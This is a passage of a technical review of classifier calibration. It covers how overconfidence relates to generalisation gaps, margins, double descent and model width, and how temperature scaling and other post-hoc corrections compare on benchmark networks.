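A network can be well calibrated on its training set and badly calibrated on new data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, use this to split the problem into two parts:

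$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

The inequality is always true, so only the size of each part matters. In their experiments, networks trained with log loss had a training ECE close to zero, even early in training, when they still made many mistakes on the training images. The second part, called the calibration generalisation gap, was never larger than the ordinary generalisation gap. These results imply that a network with similar training and test errors should be well calibrated.

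This test needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so the team used the cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a set of about 6 million artificial images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images in each of 100 epochs. Others trained on 10,000 new images in each epoch, or a million in all. Both groups did the same amount of training, but only the first could fit its training set by memorising it.

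One small vision transformer, trained on the repeated images, went through three stages:

- At batch 608, its test error was still high, but it was well calibrated.
- At batch 992, it gave most test images a confidence of 0.9 or more and had become overconfident. Its test error had fallen since batch 608, but its test ECE had risen.
- At batch 4,032, its training error and training ECE were both near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error.

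With new images in every epoch, test ECE stayed low throughout training. When networks trained on repeated sets of 500 to 10,000 images, smaller sets led to higher test error, and final test ECE rose almost in proportion to that error. The generalisation gap set an upper limit on the calibration gap in every architecture tested, including ResNets, DenseNets and MLP-Mixers, and in a version of the experiment with ten classes and 25,000 images.

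This is strong evidence that repeated training on the same data causes overconfidence, because the networks and the number of steps were the same in both groups. It is weaker evidence about the effect of network size, because the main comparison changed the data and not the network. Carrell and colleagues infer that a smaller model would also be better calibrated if it had a smaller generalisation gap.

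Neither pattern is universal. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first depends on the loss function. Its example is a ten-class classifier trained with squared error to give the true class a logit of 1 and every other class a logit of 0. Even if the classifier reaches these targets exactly, the softmax gives the true class a confidence of only e/(e + 9), or about 23%. The classifier would be right on every training image but severely underconfident, with a training ECE of 77%.

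*$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a related result for training with a penalty on the squared weights, using a smoothed measure of calibration error. It bounds this error on the training set in terms of the strength of the penalty and how close training came to the best solution. It also bounds the difference between training and population calibration error in terms of the flexibility of the model class.

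### Test error as a ceiling on ECE

The vision transformer's test ECE ended close to its test error because, for an overconfident network, test error is the highest value that ECE can reach. Suppose average confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin. The absolute values in the formula for ECE then make no difference, and

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

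An overconfident network's ECE can be no higher than its test error, and it reaches this ceiling only if the network is completely confident in every prediction. An underconfident network's ECE can exceed its test error. For example, a network that is always right but has a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of 40% and a test error of zero.

A larger network can therefore affect ECE in two opposing ways. It may fit the training set more completely and become more confident, which moves ECE closer to its ceiling, the test error. It may also make fewer mistakes on new data, which lowers the ceiling. We can write ECE as r × E, where E is the test error and r is the share of it that ECE reaches. In an overconfident network, r is the number of mistakes beyond what its confidence implies, divided by its total mistakes. The 2017 Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 made 2,800 mistakes, 1,500 more than its confidence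 implied, so r was 54%.

ECE rises with size if r increases by a larger factor than E decreases, and falls otherwise. The ScaleCNN networks that Alnemari and colleagues trained at different widths show both:

| Filters in first block | Test error (E) | ECE | ECE as a share of test error (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 58.3% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 8 | 43.3% | 3.7% | 9% |
| 16 | 33.5% | 7.3% | 22% |
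| 32 | 28.2% | 11.0% | 39% |
| 48 | 26.2% | 10.2% | 39% |
| 64 | 24.7% | 8.2% | 33% |

Up to 32 filters, the ceiling fell by about half, but ECE rose from 2% to 39% of the ceiling. This ratio, r, hardly changed between 32 and 48 filters, so the lower test error explains the fall in ECE. Between 48 and 64 filters, r fell as well. If r had stayed at 39%, ECE would have been 9.6% at 64 filters instead of 8.2%, so the lower ceiling explains only about a third of the fall in ECE between 48 and 64 filters.

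The MobileNetV2 networks in the same study show why ECE can rise without falling later. The last increase in width barely changed accuracy, so the ceiling stayed at about 30%, while r rose from about 20% to 24%.

This calculation reconciles the two trends but does not explain why r changes. Logit growth is a likely reason r rises as networks approach a complete fit, but it would not by itself make r fall in the widest ScaleCNN.

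### Curvature and margins during training

Morosini and colleagues tracked calibration and the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change, throughout training. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using five optimisers and several learning rates. Training ECE and curvature started low, then rose and later fell together. The average correlation between them ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the optimiser.

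The team explains the link through the margins. Let m<sub>i</sub> be the margin of training example i, and let Q be the average of e<sup>−m<sub>i</sub></sup>. If the network classifies all n training examples correctly, then with K classes

$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{training ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}$$

When every training prediction is correct, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so training ECE is the average amount by which confidence falls short of 1. This shortfall shrinks exponentially as the margins grow. In the two-class example, margins of 2 give Q = 0.135, so training ECE must lie between 0.068 and 0.135, and its actual value is 0.119. The curvature is also at most a multiple of Q, provided that small changes in the weights do not change the logits too much. Both training ECE and curvature therefore approach zero as the margins grow.

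Morosini and colleagues prove only an upper limit on test ECE, which is of little use once a network makes confident mistakes. A misclassified example has a negative margin, so enlarging the logits makes its e<sup>−m</sup> very large. In the two-class example, multiplying the logits by 5 raises the limit from 0.86 to about 2,200, while the actual test ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The theory explains why training calibration improves with larger margins, but it cannot predict how much test calibration worsens.

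In the experiments, the link between calibration error and curvature also weakened on new images for some optimisers. The correlation between test ECE and curvature was at least 0.96 with plain gradient descent, SGD and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat solutions. It was 0.15 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and −0.10 with Muon.

Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally. Morosini and colleagues found that it produced unusually large training margins and a training ECE near zero, while test ECE stayed high. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) describes earlier proofs that an exact version of Muon also approaches a maximum-margin solution on separable data, but with weight size measured by the spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch any input). *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*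 (2025) analyses this kind of optimiser for multiclass problems.

Morosini and colleagues describe Muon's overconfidence on test data as severe, but their results for a deeper network, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, do not single it out:

| Optimiser | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Test ECE as a share of test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.0% | 75.2% | 8.1% | 33% |
| AdamW | 0.0% | 80.7% | 6.1% | 32% |
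| Muon | 0.3% | 80.3% | 6.5% | 33% |
| SAM | 0.6% | 85.0% | 2.0% | 13% |

Muon's test ECE was lower than SGD's and close to AdamW's. The largest difference among the three was 2 percentage points, about one standard deviation of SGD's results across repeated runs. All three reached about a third of the ceiling. SAM had the lowest test ECE even though its training ECE was the highest.

The team then added penalties to the loss for margins that collapse when an image changes slightly. With Muon, test ECE fell from 6.5% to 1.9%, while training ECE rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The other three optimisers followed the same pattern, but with smaller drops in test ECE. This fits the account of logit growth, because higher training ECE in a network that gets nearly every training image right means less extreme confidence. Test accuracy also improved by up to 4.9 percentage points, so the penalties must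 have changed more than the scale of the logits.

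## How does calibration change along the double-descent curve?

In a simplified two-layer network, calibration can follow its own double-descent curve. It is worst at the interpolation threshold and improves as the network grows further. Accuracy and calibration conflict in that model because of the choice of regularisation, and adding parameters can improve both. The little evidence available from trained deep networks partly matches these results, and nearly all of it concerns width.

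### Overconfidence with more examples than parameters

A model can be overconfident without being overparametrised. Bai and colleagues studied logistic regression with many more examples than weights and no penalty on large weights. Each input x has d independent, normally distributed features. Its label is 1 with probability σ(w<sub>⋆</sub>·x), where w<sub>⋆</sub> is a vector of true weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is the logistic function. Logistic regression fits functions of exactly this form, so it could in principle find the true weights.

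They proved that the fitted classifier is still overconfident. When d and n are both large and d/n is small, among inputs given a probability p above 0.5, the share with label 1 is lower than p by about C<sub>p</sub> × d/n, where C<sub>p</sub> is positive for every such p. With ten times as many examples, the gap is therefore about a tenth as large, but the classifier remains overconfident. The ECE shrinks at the same rate.

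Classical theory holds the number of features d fixed while the number of examples n grows, and predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence are equally likely. Bai and colleagues consider their own limit more realistic, and it worked well at a moderate size. In simulations with 100 features and 400 to 10,000 examples, logistic regression was overconfident throughout, and more so with fewer examples.

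Logistic regression trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, with 3,072 features per image, was overconfident on the real labels. Using the fitted model to draw new random labels for the same images guaranteed that a logistic model was correct. Retraining on those labels made the overconfidence worse, so it does not depend on the model being too simple for the data.

### The length and angle of the fitted weights

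With two classes, one logit per input is enough. The true logit is w<sub>⋆</sub>·x, and the fitted model's logit is ŵ·x. The overconfidence at probability p depends on the length of ŵ and on the angle θ between ŵ and w<sub>⋆</sub>:

$$\Delta_p = p-\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|\cos\theta}{\|\hat w\|}\,\sigma^{-1}(p)+\|w_\star\|\sin\theta\,Z\right)\right]$$

Here σ<sup>−1</sup>(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the logit of p, and Z is a standard normal variable. The expectation is the true frequency of label 1 among inputs that receive probability p.

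The formula comes from splitting each input into a part along ŵ and a part perpendicular to it. The model's logit determines the part along ŵ, which contributes the first term of the true logit. The perpendicular part doesn't affect the model's logit, but it does affect the true logit if ŵ points in the wrong direction. The term with Z describes the resulting variation.

Suppose the true vector has length 2 and the model gives each input in a group a 0.9 probability of having label 1. The table shows how often the label is 1 in that group.

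| Length of ŵ relative to w<sub>⋆</sub> | Angle | True frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 0.90 |
| 1.25 | 0° | 0.85 |
| 1 | 30° | 0.83 |
| 1.25 | 30° | 0.78 |

A weight vector that is too long exaggerates every logit. If its angle is wrong, the logit is only partly informative, so the true frequency is closer to 0.5 than the predicted probability is.

Fitting the weights to data tends to cause both errors. Chance patterns in the labels push ŵ in random directions, and when there are many features, nearly all of these directions are at right angles to w<sub>⋆</sub>. Adding a perpendicular error to a vector turns it and makes it longer. This error grows with the number of features per example.

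In this example, a vector that is 30° off would have to be about a quarter shorter than the true one to be calibrated. Logistic regression doesn't shorten the vector because it picks the length that works best on the training examples, whose chance patterns it has partly learned. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty on large weights generally reduces calibration error as long as it shortens ŵ without turning it too far from w<sub>⋆</sub>, though the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best one for calibration.

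### A case of underconfidence

The direction of the error depends on the shape of σ. Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic function with other increasing functions that run from 0 to 1, and matched the loss to each function so that the true weights still gave the lowest expected loss. When d/n is small, the overconfidence at p is approximately

$$\Delta_p \approx \frac{d}{n}\,\bigl(a\,z\,\sigma'(z)-b\,\sigma''(z)\bigr),\qquad z=\sigma^{-1}(p)$$

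where a and b are positive numbers that do not depend on p. For p above 0.5, z is positive and σ is rising, so the first term always adds overconfidence. The second depends on how σ bends. The logistic function flattens out as z increases from zero, so σ″ is negative and this term adds overconfidence as well.

Underconfidence requires a function that bends upwards strongly enough for the second term to outweigh the first. The paper's example is, apart from small adjustments, σ(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π. It is almost flat near zero, so a logit of 1 corresponds to a probability of only 0.513, compared with 0.73 for the logistic function. In a simulation with 100 features and 10,000 examples, the classifier was underconfident only for probabilities between 0.5 and 0.51. No such function can make the classifier underconfident at every p above 0.5, because the function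 must flatten as it approaches 1.

### Adding parameters without changing the task

Overconfidence growing with d/n in logistic regression doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are worse calibrated. In logistic regression, d is both the number of weights and the number of input features, so increasing it adds parameters but also makes the task harder, because there are more true weights to learn from the same number of examples. Widening an image classifier adds parameters without changing the photographs.

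Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separated the two. They used a random features model, which is a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer:

$$\hat f(x)=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\theta_j\,\phi(F_j\cdot x)\right)$$

The inputs have d normally distributed features, F<sub>j</sub> holds the fixed weights of hidden unit j, and φ is a nonlinear function. Training adjusts only the N output weights θ<sub>j</sub>, by minimising log loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². The number of hidden units N can change without changing the inputs, the labels or the number of examples.

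The main experiment used two training examples per input feature (n/d = 2). The labels were so noisy that even a classifier using the true probabilities would have got 33% of them wrong. Clarté and colleagues derived exact formulas for the limit in which n, d and N are all large, and simulations with 200 input features matched these formulas.

Calibration was measured mainly at a stated probability of 0.75, as 0.75 minus the average true probability of the inputs that received it. The table shows how calibration changed as N increased, for four ways of choosing the penalty.

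| Choice of penalty λ | Test error | Calibration at 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to zero | Peaks at the threshold | Always overconfident, with a peak at the threshold |
| Lowest test error | Best of the four, no peak | Always overconfident, with a peak near the threshold |
| Lowest test log loss | Slightly higher, no peak | Better, but shifts from overconfident to underconfident |
| Empirical Bayes | Almost the same as for log loss | Very close to calibrated, no peak |

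They report similar behaviour at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, and for ECE.

### At the threshold and beyond

In this model, the interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a linear classifier on the hidden units' outputs can separate the two classes in the training set. With almost no regularization penalty, calibration at this threshold is as bad as it can be without the predictions being worse than chance. Inputs with a predicted probability of 0.75 belong to the predicted class only half the time.

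The formula of Bai and colleagues suggests how this can happen. The true frequency falls to 0.5 if the fitted weight vector is orthogonal to the true one or extremely long. At the threshold, the boundary barely separates the training examples, so their margins are tiny and confident predictions on them require enormous weights. Adding hidden units makes wider margins possible, so smaller weights are enough.

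The improvement beyond the threshold depends on the tiny penalty (0.0001 in some of the computations). Without it, the weights would grow without limit once the classes were separable. Only inputs almost exactly on the boundary would then receive a probability of 0.75, and they would be split evenly between the classes, however large the network was.

Choosing λ for the lowest test error removes the peak in test error but not the peak in calibration error. Test error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, so this choice does not limit the vector's length. Log loss depends on both direction and length, so choosing λ to minimize log loss gives better probabilities but slightly lower accuracy.

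Clarté and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and calibration. It applies to the choice of penalty for a network of a given size and does not mean that larger networks must be worse calibrated. With almost no penalty, adding hidden units beyond the threshold lowered both test error and overconfidence. They conclude that overparametrisation can improve calibration when the number of examples is fixed. More parameters do not always help, however. With λ chosen for log loss, the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident as N grew.

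The peak in calibration error also depends on the data. In a second experiment, Clarté and colleagues used ten examples per input feature and added no extra noise to the true logits. Calibration error had no peak near the threshold, and test errors differed less between penalties. Because both the amount of data and the noise had changed, we cannot tell from this experiment which change removed the peak.

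### Averaging over possible weights

The empirical Bayes classifier is a Bayes predictor, so it averages the probabilities from all possible weight settings instead of relying on one. If two equally good settings assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 to the same class for an input, their average is 0.75. The classifier is therefore less confident where the data don't determine the answer.

The penalty λ sets the prior over weights, and a smaller λ makes large weights more probable. Empirical Bayes chooses the λ that maximises the evidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the training labels before it is fitted to them. If λ is too small, the prior is spread over many large weights, most of which predict the labels badly, while if λ is too large, the prior gives little probability to weights that would predict them well. The best value lies in between, and finding it requires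 no held-out data.

Averaging prevents overconfidence only with a good choice of λ. When Clarté and colleagues used the same averaging with the λ that gave the lowest test error, the classifier was overconfident again. Its test error differed from the ordinary classifier's by only about 0.00001. Averaging over weights that are generally too large still gives probabilities that are too extreme.

Exact averaging is slow in large models, so developers often use the Laplace approximation. It replaces the distribution of plausible weights with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, which is wider in directions where the loss curves less. In the model of Clarté and colleagues, the approximation never changes the predicted class and always lowers confidence.

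Lower confidence helps an overconfident classifier, but it harmed the classifier whose λ was chosen for log loss, which was already well calibrated. In the experiment with ten examples per feature, the Laplace approximation made large networks underconfident. Clarté and colleagues conclude that the approximation is an unreliable way to control calibration because its effect depends heavily on the amount of data and noise.

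### Why rescaling removes the peak

In the random features model, temperature scaling removed the calibration peak at the threshold and left a calibration error of about 0.1 percentage points, whether λ was chosen to minimize test error or log loss.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, help to explain why dividing the logits by one number can be enough. They studied linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, in the limit where n and d grow together. If w<sub>⋆</sub> has length 1, they show that the calibrated probability for an input is

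$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{\hat w\cdot x}{\|\hat w\|}+\sin\theta\,Z\right)\right]$$

This removes the effect of the fitted vector's length, and adds more noise the further its direction is from the true one. It adds no noise when the two directions match, and gives every input the same probability when they are at right angles. Li and Sur prove that no other function of the model's logit comes closer to the true probabilities, in either squared error or log loss. One can estimate the angle from the training data if the correlations between the features are known.

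If σ is the cumulative normal distribution, which closely resembles a rescaled logistic function, averaging over the noise has the same effect as multiplying the logit by a constant. In the earlier example, with an angle of 30° and 25% excess length, dividing the logits by about 1.7 corrects the predictions. A predicted probability of 0.9 then becomes 0.78, which matches the true frequency in the table. Shortening the weights in this way compensates for the error in their direction, at least on average.

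Li and Sur prove that Platt scaling, which multiplies the logits by one number and adds another, finds this correction when the held-out set is large enough. The result also applies to overparametrised models, which they illustrate with a regularised classifier that had 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples.

A calibrated 0.75 can still be wrong for individual inputs, since the right probability may be 0.6 for some and 0.9 for others. To measure this, Clarté and colleagues compared each stated probability with the best one derivable from the training data. Even after temperature scaling, the best probabilities for inputs with a stated 0.75 varied more near the interpolation threshold than away from it. They varied less when λ was chosen to minimize test error than when it was chosen to minimize log loss. Choosing λ for accuracy and then applying temperature scaling therefore gave the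 lowest test error, good calibration and the most informative probabilities. In this model, accuracy and calibration no longer conflict if there are enough held-out data to fit the temperature.

### A similar effect in regression

A model that predicts numbers can also state its uncertainty, and the stated uncertainty affects how sharply its log loss peaks. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes*, studied Gaussian processes. These models base each prediction on the similarity between inputs and give it as a normal distribution. If e is the squared error of the average prediction for a new input, and γ is the noise variance that the model assumes, then the log loss is

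$$\frac{e}{2\gamma}+\frac{v}{2\gamma}+\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\gamma)$$

where v is the variance that comes from uncertainty about the function itself. They prove that when γ is small enough, this loss shows double descent exactly when the squared error does.

Suppose e rises from 0.2 to 1 at the peak and v is negligible. A model with γ fixed at 0.01 is badly overconfident, and its log loss rises by 40. If γ always equals the model's actual squared error, the loss rises by only 0.8. Correct uncertainty makes the peak much smaller but cannot remove it, because the predictions have become worse.

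Hodgkinson and colleagues also prove that if λ is chosen to maximise the evidence, the evidence improves steadily with the number of input features. This gives only limited support for empirical Bayes, because the evidence measures how well the model accounts for its training data, and the cross-validation scores can still peak. They varied the number of input features rather than the number of parameters, so their curves do not isolate the effect of model size.

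### Trained networks of different widths

The random features model leaves out much of what happens in a deep network. Its inputs are normally distributed, although Clarté and colleagues argue that this is often a good approximation when there are many features. More importantly, the model has no feature learning, because training never changes the first layer. Widening a real network can also change which features its layers learn, which may affect calibration in ways the model cannot predict.

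Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, provide some of the best evidence from trained networks. They trained VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with between 2 and 181 filters in its first group of layers (the usual number is 64). They kept the depth fixed and adjusted weight decay and dropout separately for each width.

Accuracy improved steadily with width, but the log loss fell, rose and fell again. After temperature scaling, the log loss fell steadily too, and the gap between it and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of parameters. The rise in the original log loss therefore came entirely from logits of the wrong scale. This pattern resembles the random features model with λ chosen for test error, in which regularisation removed the peak in error but not the one in calibration.

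Log loss also falls when accuracy improves, so its second fall does not show that the widest networks were better calibrated. The best temperature kept increasing with width, which suggests that wider networks needed a stronger correction. Lobacheva and colleagues suspect that log loss would peak even after temperature scaling in networks whose accuracy shows double descent, such as the unregularised ones that Nakkiran and colleagues trained for thousands of epochs.

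Cheng and Spiegel's random-label experiment gives a more direct measure of calibration error. When the labels are random, no network can separate likely labels from unlikely ones, so the refinement part of the log loss is log 10 at every width and the rest is calibration error.

The log loss peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell as the networks grew wider, so calibration error also followed a double-descent curve. Near the peak, calibration error was about 6.36. A network would have about the same error if it always gave one class a probability of 99.94%, divided the rest equally among the other nine, and was right only 10% of the time. The approximate Bayes predictor had almost no calibration error at any width, much as empirical Bayes stayed calibrated in the random features model.

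Random labels make this measurement possible but unrepresentative. With 20% label noise, the log loss of individual networks also peaked, but so did their error on correctly labelled images. The peak in log loss therefore reflects both worse calibration and worse predictions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, also found double descent in both error and log loss when they varied the width of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Averaging over several trained networks and nearby weight settings reduced both peaks.

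Fewer studies measure ECE itself. The ScaleCNN networks of Alnemari and colleagues also had a calibration peak without an error peak, but it is unclear whether that peak was at the interpolation threshold. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) compared Wide ResNets of different widths, but plotted only how averaging over separately trained networks changed ECE. Averaging reduced ECE in wide networks and increased it in narrow ones. Because averaging tends to lower confidence, this would be expected if only the wide networks were clearly overconfident.

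### Depth

The theory of Clarté and colleagues does not cover depth, because their model always has two layers. The experiments that measure log loss or ECE along a double-descent curve in trained networks also vary width rather than depth.

The closest evidence on depth comes from two studies, each covering half of the question. Guo and colleagues measured ECE but did not locate the interpolation threshold. Nichani and colleagues kept all their networks past the threshold but reported test loss, which rose with depth. That rise could have come from more mistakes, worse calibration or both. Separating these causes would require an experiment that adds layers at a fixed width, from below the threshold to well beyond it, and records test error, ECE and log loss before and after temperature scaling.

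## How does temperature scaling restore calibration, and what can it not repair?

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number, the temperature, which developers fit on held-out data. It works well when the logits are simply too large, as they tend to be when training continues after the network has fitted every example. It never changes the predicted class, so a larger network keeps its advantage in accuracy. But it applies the same correction everywhere, so it cannot repair calibration errors that differ between classes, inputs or datasets.

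### The procedure

Developers first train the network and freeze its weights. They then run it on labelled examples that they kept out of training, called the calibration set, and record the logits. With temperature T, the probability of class k becomes

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

They choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set and use it for every later prediction. They need a third set of examples to test the result, because T looks slightly better on the examples used to fit it than on others. For the CIFAR datasets, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, fitted T on 5,000 and tested on 10,000.

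The table shows what different temperatures do to the logits 4, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.41, 0.31, 0.28 |

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. As T grows, the probabilities approach 1/3 each, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the first class approaches 1. The order of the classes is the same in every row because dividing two numbers by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. The network's answers and accuracy therefore don't change.

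*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. Anyone who can see a model's probabilities for all classes can therefore apply temperature scaling without access to the logits or the model.

### Fitting the temperature

The search for T is easiest to follow in terms of β = 1/T, which multiplies the logits. The slope of the log loss on a calibration set of n examples is

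$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_{k} p_{ik}\,z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

The inner sum is the average logit the true class would have if labels occurred as often as the network's probabilities imply. The last term is the true class's actual logit. In an overconfident network, the inner sum is larger on average because the true class often has a low logit. The slope is then positive, so raising T, which shrinks β, lowers the loss until the two averages match.

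The slope of the loss never decreases as β grows, so the loss is convex and a simple search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Guo and colleagues found the minimum in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second.

The two-class network with margins of 10 and 90% test accuracy shows the result. At temperature T its margins shrink to 10/T, and the log loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy:

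$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10/T}} = 0.9 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{10/T} = 9 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = \frac{10}{\ln 9} \approx 4.55$$

Confidence drops from 0.99995 to 0.90, ECE from 10% to zero and log loss from 1.00 to 0.325. Test error is still 10%.

Fitting the temperature on the training set would give the opposite correction, because when the network makes no mistakes, log loss keeps falling as the logits grow. Mattei and Loureiro note that a small calibration set can cause the same failure by chance. A network with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, though this also rules out correcting underconfidence. Another is to smooth the labels slightly, so that no class has a target probability of 0 or 1.

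Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used the same formula to test yes-or-no forecasts. If the best β differed clearly from 1, the forecasts were not calibrated.

### Comparison with other corrections

All of these methods belong to a family called post-hoc calibration, because they correct a finished model using only its outputs. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of such methods, notes that calibration sets are usually small, so the correction has to come from a restricted family of functions. Guo and colleagues compared several families:

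- Platt scaling, for two classes, also adds a number to the rescaled logit, which can correct a general bias towards one of the classes.
- Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and its own added number, which makes 2K numbers for K classes.
- Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus an added number, which takes K² + K numbers.
- Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the share of positive cases there.
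- Isotonic regression also produces a staircase of values, but it chooses the edges of the steps from the data and never lets a higher original probability receive a lower corrected one.

With more than two classes, the last two methods correct each class separately and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table gives ECE with 15 bins for some of the networks.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
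| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.0% | 0.58% | 0.81% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% | 4.99% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-32 | 15.0% | 2.32% | 2.57% | 24.44% | 3.01% | 5.85% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.09% | 13.24% | 6.48% | 2.35% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | no result | 4.36% | 4.77% |
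| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.0% | 21.13% | 4.34% | 5.22% |

Temperature scaling was the best or nearly the best method for every image classifier, but it did less well on text. For a three-layer network that sorted news articles into 20 categories, it lowered ECE from 8.02% to 4.11%, while histogram binning reached 3.6%. On Reuters articles, where the network's ECE was already only 0.85%, it made no improvement. The image results are consistent with newer measurements in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), where temperature scaling lowered the ECE of four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from 3.5–4.6% to 1.1–1.8%.

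Vector scaling can do everything that temperature scaling can, but on these networks it learned nearly the same multiplier for every class. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional". Logit growth would produce this pattern because it enlarges all the logits together.

Matrix scaling failed with many classes because it had too many parameters to fit. With 10 classes it has 110 parameters, and 5,000 calibration images were enough. With 100 classes it has 10,100, about two per image, so it could fit chance patterns in the calibration set and became overconfident itself. On CIFAR-100 it also raised the ResNet's test error from 27.8% to 38.8%. On ImageNet it has more than a million parameters, and the fit did not converge.

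Histogram binning had a similar drawback that ECE does not measure. On ImageNet, it raised the test error of the 152-layer ResNet from 22.3% to 48.1%. The calibration set had 25,000 images, or about 25 per class, so the corrected probabilities were probably noisy enough to rank the wrong class first. Isotonic regression raised the test error only to 22.9%.

### More flexible corrections with regularisation

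Matrix scaling failed in 2017 because 5,000 images were too few to fit its 10,100 unrestricted parameters, so its failure does not show that a single parameter is the right correction. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that the best correction can be curved even in a simple problem with two classes, where the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution.

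Suppose two classes are equally common and the network's logits are normally distributed within each, with mean −2 and standard deviation 1 in the first class and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in the second. The second class's logits are more spread out, so it produces more of the extreme logits in both directions. An input with a logit of −2 has a 6% chance of belonging to the second class, but an input with a logit of −6 has a 33% chance. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier always assign the second class a lower probability at the lower logit, so they can't reproduce this pattern. If both classes had the same spread, Platt scaling could correct the probabilities.

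Berta and colleagues therefore kept matrix scaling but applied temperature scaling first and penalised any further change to the logits. The penalties are stronger when there are many classes and weaker when there are many calibration examples, so the method stays close to temperature scaling unless the data support a more complex correction. The table shows how much each method changed the log loss of networks trained on CIFAR-100, with negative numbers for improvements.

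| Network | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling without penalties | Matrix scaling with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | −0.134 | +8.2 | −0.273 |
| DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | +29.0 | −0.970 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | −0.858 | +25.5 | −0.869 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.4 | −0.608 |

Temperature scaling achieved about 99% of the more flexible method's improvement for the three deeper networks, but only half for LeNet. The deeper networks needed the largest corrections, and a single number was nearly enough to make them, which again suggests that their main problem was the scale of the logits.

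Temperature scaling helped less on tabular data. Berta and colleagues ran 1,365 experiments on 65 tabular datasets, with models such as decision trees and small neural networks. Temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.015 on average. Regularised matrix scaling lowered it by 0.021 and was better than every alternative by a statistically significant margin. Most of these models had stopped training when their validation log loss was lowest, so they probably had less overconfidence for temperature scaling to correct.

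They also found that the original 2017 code for temperature scaling sometimes stopped before it reached the best T. On the tabular data, this code made log loss worse on average. Its developers have since fixed the problem, but results from the old code may understate what the method can do.

### Do larger networks keep their advantage?

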